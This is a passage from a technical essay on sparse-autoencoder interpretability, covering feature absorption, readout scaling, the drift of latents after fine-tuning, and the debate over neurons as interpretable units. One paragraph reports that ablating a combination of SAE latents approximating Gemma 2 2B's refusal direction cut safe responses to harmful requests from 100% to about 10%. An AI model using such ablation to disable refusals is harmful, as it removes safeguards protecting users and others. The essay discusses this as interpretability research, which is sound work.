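This requires negative coefficients. It might also explain why latents from the negative prompt improved Google DeepMind's wedding vector so much, since subtracting them could have cancelled whatever else the positive latents added.

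Absorption is a related problem. Suppose the SAE has a general latent for r, but recipes are so common that it also has a merged latent for "recipe with the rule". The merged latent can represent both the recipe and the rule by itself, so the general latent stays inactive on recipes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* credits this observation to a 2024 paper by Chanin and colleagues. Adding the general latent's decoder vector would still switch the rule on everywhere, because that vector is r. But someone who used the general latent to monitor the rule would miss every recipe, and ablating it would leave the rule intact on recipes.

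### Directions that vary too little to earn a latent

Now suppose a rule adds a vector of length s to a share p of all tokens, and nothing else in the dictionary covers it. Without a latent for the rule, the best the SAE can do is include the average, ps, in the decoder's constant. This leaves an average squared error of p(1 − p)s². A latent would remove the error, but it would add λp to the penalty, where λ is the cost of one active latent. The latent lowers the loss only if

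(1 − p)s² > λ

This condition doesn't depend on how strongly the direction affects the model's output. With λ = 0.05, a rule that adds a vector of length 0.2 never gets a latent, even if that vector determines every answer, because s² is only 0.04. A vector of length 1 gets one unless it is present on more than 95% of tokens.

In that last case, the decoder's constant covers almost all of it. Makelov and colleagues liken this constant to the average activation, which includes anything that is always present. The vectors from narrow fine-tuning are a likely example, since the adapter in Gemma 3 12B added nearly the same vector to unrelated text. An SAE trained on that model's activations could reconstruct them well without a latent for the rule. Before concluding that such an SAE has missed a direction, a researcher should also compare the direction with the decoder's constant.

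An SAE also has a limited number of latents. A latent reduces the total reconstruction error by about p(1 − p)s², so training favors common features over a rare rule of the same length. This fits the finding that an SAE trained on web text had no single good latent for refusal.

Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs tend to learn features of larger magnitude. Their main experiment gives an idea of what happens when activations vary a lot along the relevant directions. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with the name that appears only once. For each attribute of a sentence, such as which name is the right answer, they computed a direction by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for sentences with that attribute. Some SAEs trained only on such sentences could edit the attributes about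 as well as these directions. Every training sentence followed the rule with different names, so the attributes accounted for much of the variation.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, October 2026) distinguishes how much activations vary along a direction from how much that direction affects the output. It studies the linear readout that turns the last activation into token scores. The readout multiplies some directions by much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the activation along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on the scores therefore fits the amplified direction first.

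In the middle of a network, by contrast, the SAE trains on activations that later layers have not yet amplified. Its loss therefore penalizes an error along a direction that controls the answer no more than an equal error along a direction that later layers ignore.

Xiao and Wilson's synthetic data show that weighting each error by its effect on the output can make things worse, even though it seems a natural fix. Each example was a sum of two of 16 known directions in eight dimensions, and the largest multiplier was 100 times the smallest. They matched each SAE's latents one to one with the true directions, then scored the SAE by the average cosine between the matched pairs.

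| Where the examples were simple sums | SAE trained before scaling | SAE trained after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0.836 | 0.503 |
| After scaling | 0.482 | 0.836 |

The SAE did best in the space where the examples were sparse sums, but for a real model, nobody knows in advance which space that is. In a separate test with examples that were sparse before scaling, removing the scaling raised recovery from 0.506 to 0.913.

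With three language models, SAEs trained on unscaled activations reconstructed those activations better in all 18 settings, and SAEs trained on the scores reconstructed the scores better in 17, so the training loss affects what an SAE reconstructs well. In a test with small sets of output labels, longer training reduced such a difference in reconstruction from 0.0198 to 0.0016. A direction that seems to be missing from an SAE may therefore just need more training. These experiments cover only the readout, so the size of the effect at a middle layer is untested.

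### An autoencoder older than the fine-tuning

Researchers often use an SAE trained on the original model to look for a rule learned in fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured how far the SAE's latents drift after fine-tuning. It fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and ran the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The table shows the results at layer 22 of 26. The last column is the length of the change in the activation relative to the activation's own length, calculated from the cosine on the assumption that fine-tuning left the activation's length the same.

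| Task | Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latent values | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence entails another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 28% |
| School maths | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 25% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 20% |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 22% |

At layer 7, the lowest latent cosine was still 0.874, so an old SAE seems safer to use at early layers. The paper's introduction gives 0.509 as the lowest value at layer 22, perhaps for an SAE of a different size.

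The paper treats the activations as almost unchanged and the latents as revealing a hidden divergence. But a cosine of 0.96 allows a change more than a quarter as long as the activation itself. The activation's cosine also includes the component that all activations share. Suppose this component makes up 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning doesn't alter it. An overall cosine of 0.96 then leaves

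(0.96 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.6

for the rest. An SAE can cover the shared component with its constant, so its latents mostly describe the rest, and a latent cosine of about 0.6 would be unsurprising. Comparing the activations after subtracting their average would show how much of the drift comes from the SAE.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) take the more optimistic view that fine-tuning mostly recombines features the model already had. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six models, at three depths each, and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching to the chat model. The increase was very small for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to conversations in those models' pretraining data.

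Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13–17% of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most, with cosines below 0.9. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the latents active in at least one version of the model were active in both. The SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation was still closer to it than the base activation was, with 30–70% of the squared error. They conclude that the old dictionary remains valid and only the choice of latents changes. But selecting tokens with large differences makes this result easier to get. If two activations of equal length have a cosine below 0.9, their squared distance is more than 20% of their squared length, so any SAE with a smaller squared error than that would come closer to the chat activation than the base activation does.

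Their refusal experiment is more relevant to finding a rule. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, they chose the latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The combination's cosine similarity to that direction was 0.10 with one latent, 0.30 with eight and 0.51 with 64. Sixty-four random vectors would reach about 0.17 at most. Ablating the 64-latent version cut safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, the same as ablating the original direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When they chose 64 latents by the base model's activations instead, ablation left about 70% of responses safe and addition almost never caused a refusal. The two sets shared only five latents.

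So an SAE trained before fine-tuning can capture enough of a new rule's direction to control the behaviour, but it may need dozens of latents. Galichin and colleagues allowed only positive coefficients. If some of those latents also encoded contexts, a method that could subtract the contexts might have needed fewer latents.

Both papers found that different latents become active after fine-tuning, so they agree more than their framing suggests. Neither a low latent cosine nor a small average loss shows whether a particular rule is still there. A rule's direction may account for so little of the variance that a 2% loss could remove it entirely.

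### Different seeds and longer prompts

The random starting weights matter because many dictionaries have nearly the same loss. In the ten-context example, an SAE with 15 latents has room for some merged latents but not all ten, and the starting weights may determine which of the ten it learns.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found such differences across three language models, several layers and two datasets. The 30% overlap between SAEs with 131,000 latents comes from an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs would also share 30% if each picked its 131,000 latents at random from 437,000 equally useful ones. Real latents aren't equally useful, so 437,000 is only a rough estimate of how many alternatives there are. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Most of the evidence on steering directions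 comes from one SAE per layer, so training a second with a different seed would be a simple way to check a surprising count.

Even within one SAE, the set of active latents can change a lot when the prompt changes a little. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the latents active on a noun across 200 sequences with up to five adjectives, such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's latents, and the share grew with the number of adjectives, so an adjective does not simply add its own latents to the noun's. The detailed results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models of up to 27 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

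The threshold is part of the explanation, since a latent just above it switches off if its input falls slightly. When the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers, it detected about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers. On the noun itself, about 80% of these had inputs near zero at the layer where they disappeared. Few had strongly negative inputs, so the adjectives had mostly removed the input that kept the latents active, without suppressing them.

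Absorption probably isn't the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, lost latents at similar rates. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable because every newly active latent displaces another.

For a rule, this means a latent active on "hot →" may be inactive when the same words follow a page of instructions. Steering could still work, because adding the latent's decoder vector doesn't depend on whether the latent is active. Selecting latents by their activity on a few short prompts is riskier.

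### In the model or in the dictionary?

If a direction needs 40 latents, the model itself may use 40 separate components, or the SAE may have split up something that the model treats as one. *Beyond a Bag of Features* describes this question as unsettled for SAE latents in general. In its experiments with wide SAEs trained on synthetic activations made by adding known features, the latents for a combination closely matched those for its parts. Real activations evidently differ from these sums. Some of the lost latents may therefore reflect the model, which computes something different for "shovel" after it has read "yellow".

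Training more SAEs can't fully show whether the spread comes from the model or from the SAE. If one seed finds a single latent for a direction and another finds ten, the spread is at least partly an accident of training. But if every seed finds ten, the model may still use only r, because the sparsity penalty may have favoured ten merged latents each time.

An experiment without an SAE would be more informative. Researchers could estimate the rule's direction from recipes alone and then use it to steer medical text. If it flips as many answers as a direction estimated from medical text, the model probably uses one direction for both, so any splitting would come from the SAE. If it flips fewer, the model may represent the rule differently in each context.

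A direction averaged over all ten contexts can't distinguish these cases. Suppose the model has a separate direction rᵢ for each context. The average has a cosine of 0.32 with each rᵢ, so adding enough of it would switch the rule on in every context, just as a single general direction would.

For some rules, the model seems to hold both a general version and versions tied to the prompt's format. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors, which were computed without an SAE, depended heavily on the prompt's format, while vectors from other attention heads worked across formats. An SAE could reasonably learn latents for all of these versions.

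### Neurons as the natural units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers don't need SAEs to find a model's basic parts, because its neurons are already understandable. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. The output vector therefore plays the same role as a latent's decoder vector, but it is already part of the model.

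The essay disputes the evidence for superposition, including some that Cammarata helped to publish. In InceptionV1, an early image model, a car feature seemed to be packed into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that a neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts turns out to detect V-shapes. Retraining the model with a better architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

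Cammarata argues that neurons mostly grow by branching from what they already detect to related concepts. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In smaller versions of the image model, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This looks much like feature splitting, except that it happens in the model itself.

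For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those MLPs' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The paper acknowledges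 that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Two other groups have found support for using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to seemingly unrelated questions about the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

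Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

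The newsletter thezvi points out that the 90% isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project could interpret, although commentators often compare them. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, for which Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large increase, but the definition of an interpretable neuron may also have changed.

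The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the loss within 2.9% of normal. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one MLP that processes every token. If its neurons are counted, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. These results weaken the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't test whether each neuron has a clear meaning.

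A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence about any particular rule. Suppose a rule matters on one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens from 2 to 6. The average loss then rises from 2 to 2.004, or 0.2%. A model could lose many such rules and stay within the 2.9% limit.

Even if a model's neurons were clean, a single neuron might not hold each rule. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If rules work the same way, a rule's direction would be spread across many neurons before any SAE splits it further.

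Neurons could still be useful for finding and steering rules. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer about as well as trained methods. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining, which agrees with Galichin and colleagues' view of SAE latents.

Researchers could test where the spreading comes from by taking a direction known to steer a rule and rebuilding it twice, once from the output vectors of neurons in earlier layers and once from the decoder vectors of an SAE. They would compare how many of each it takes to recover most of the steering effect. If five neurons are enough but the SAE needs 50 latents, the dictionary is responsible for most of the spread. If it takes 50 of either, the model may build the rule from many parts, although later layers could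 still read their sum as a single direction.
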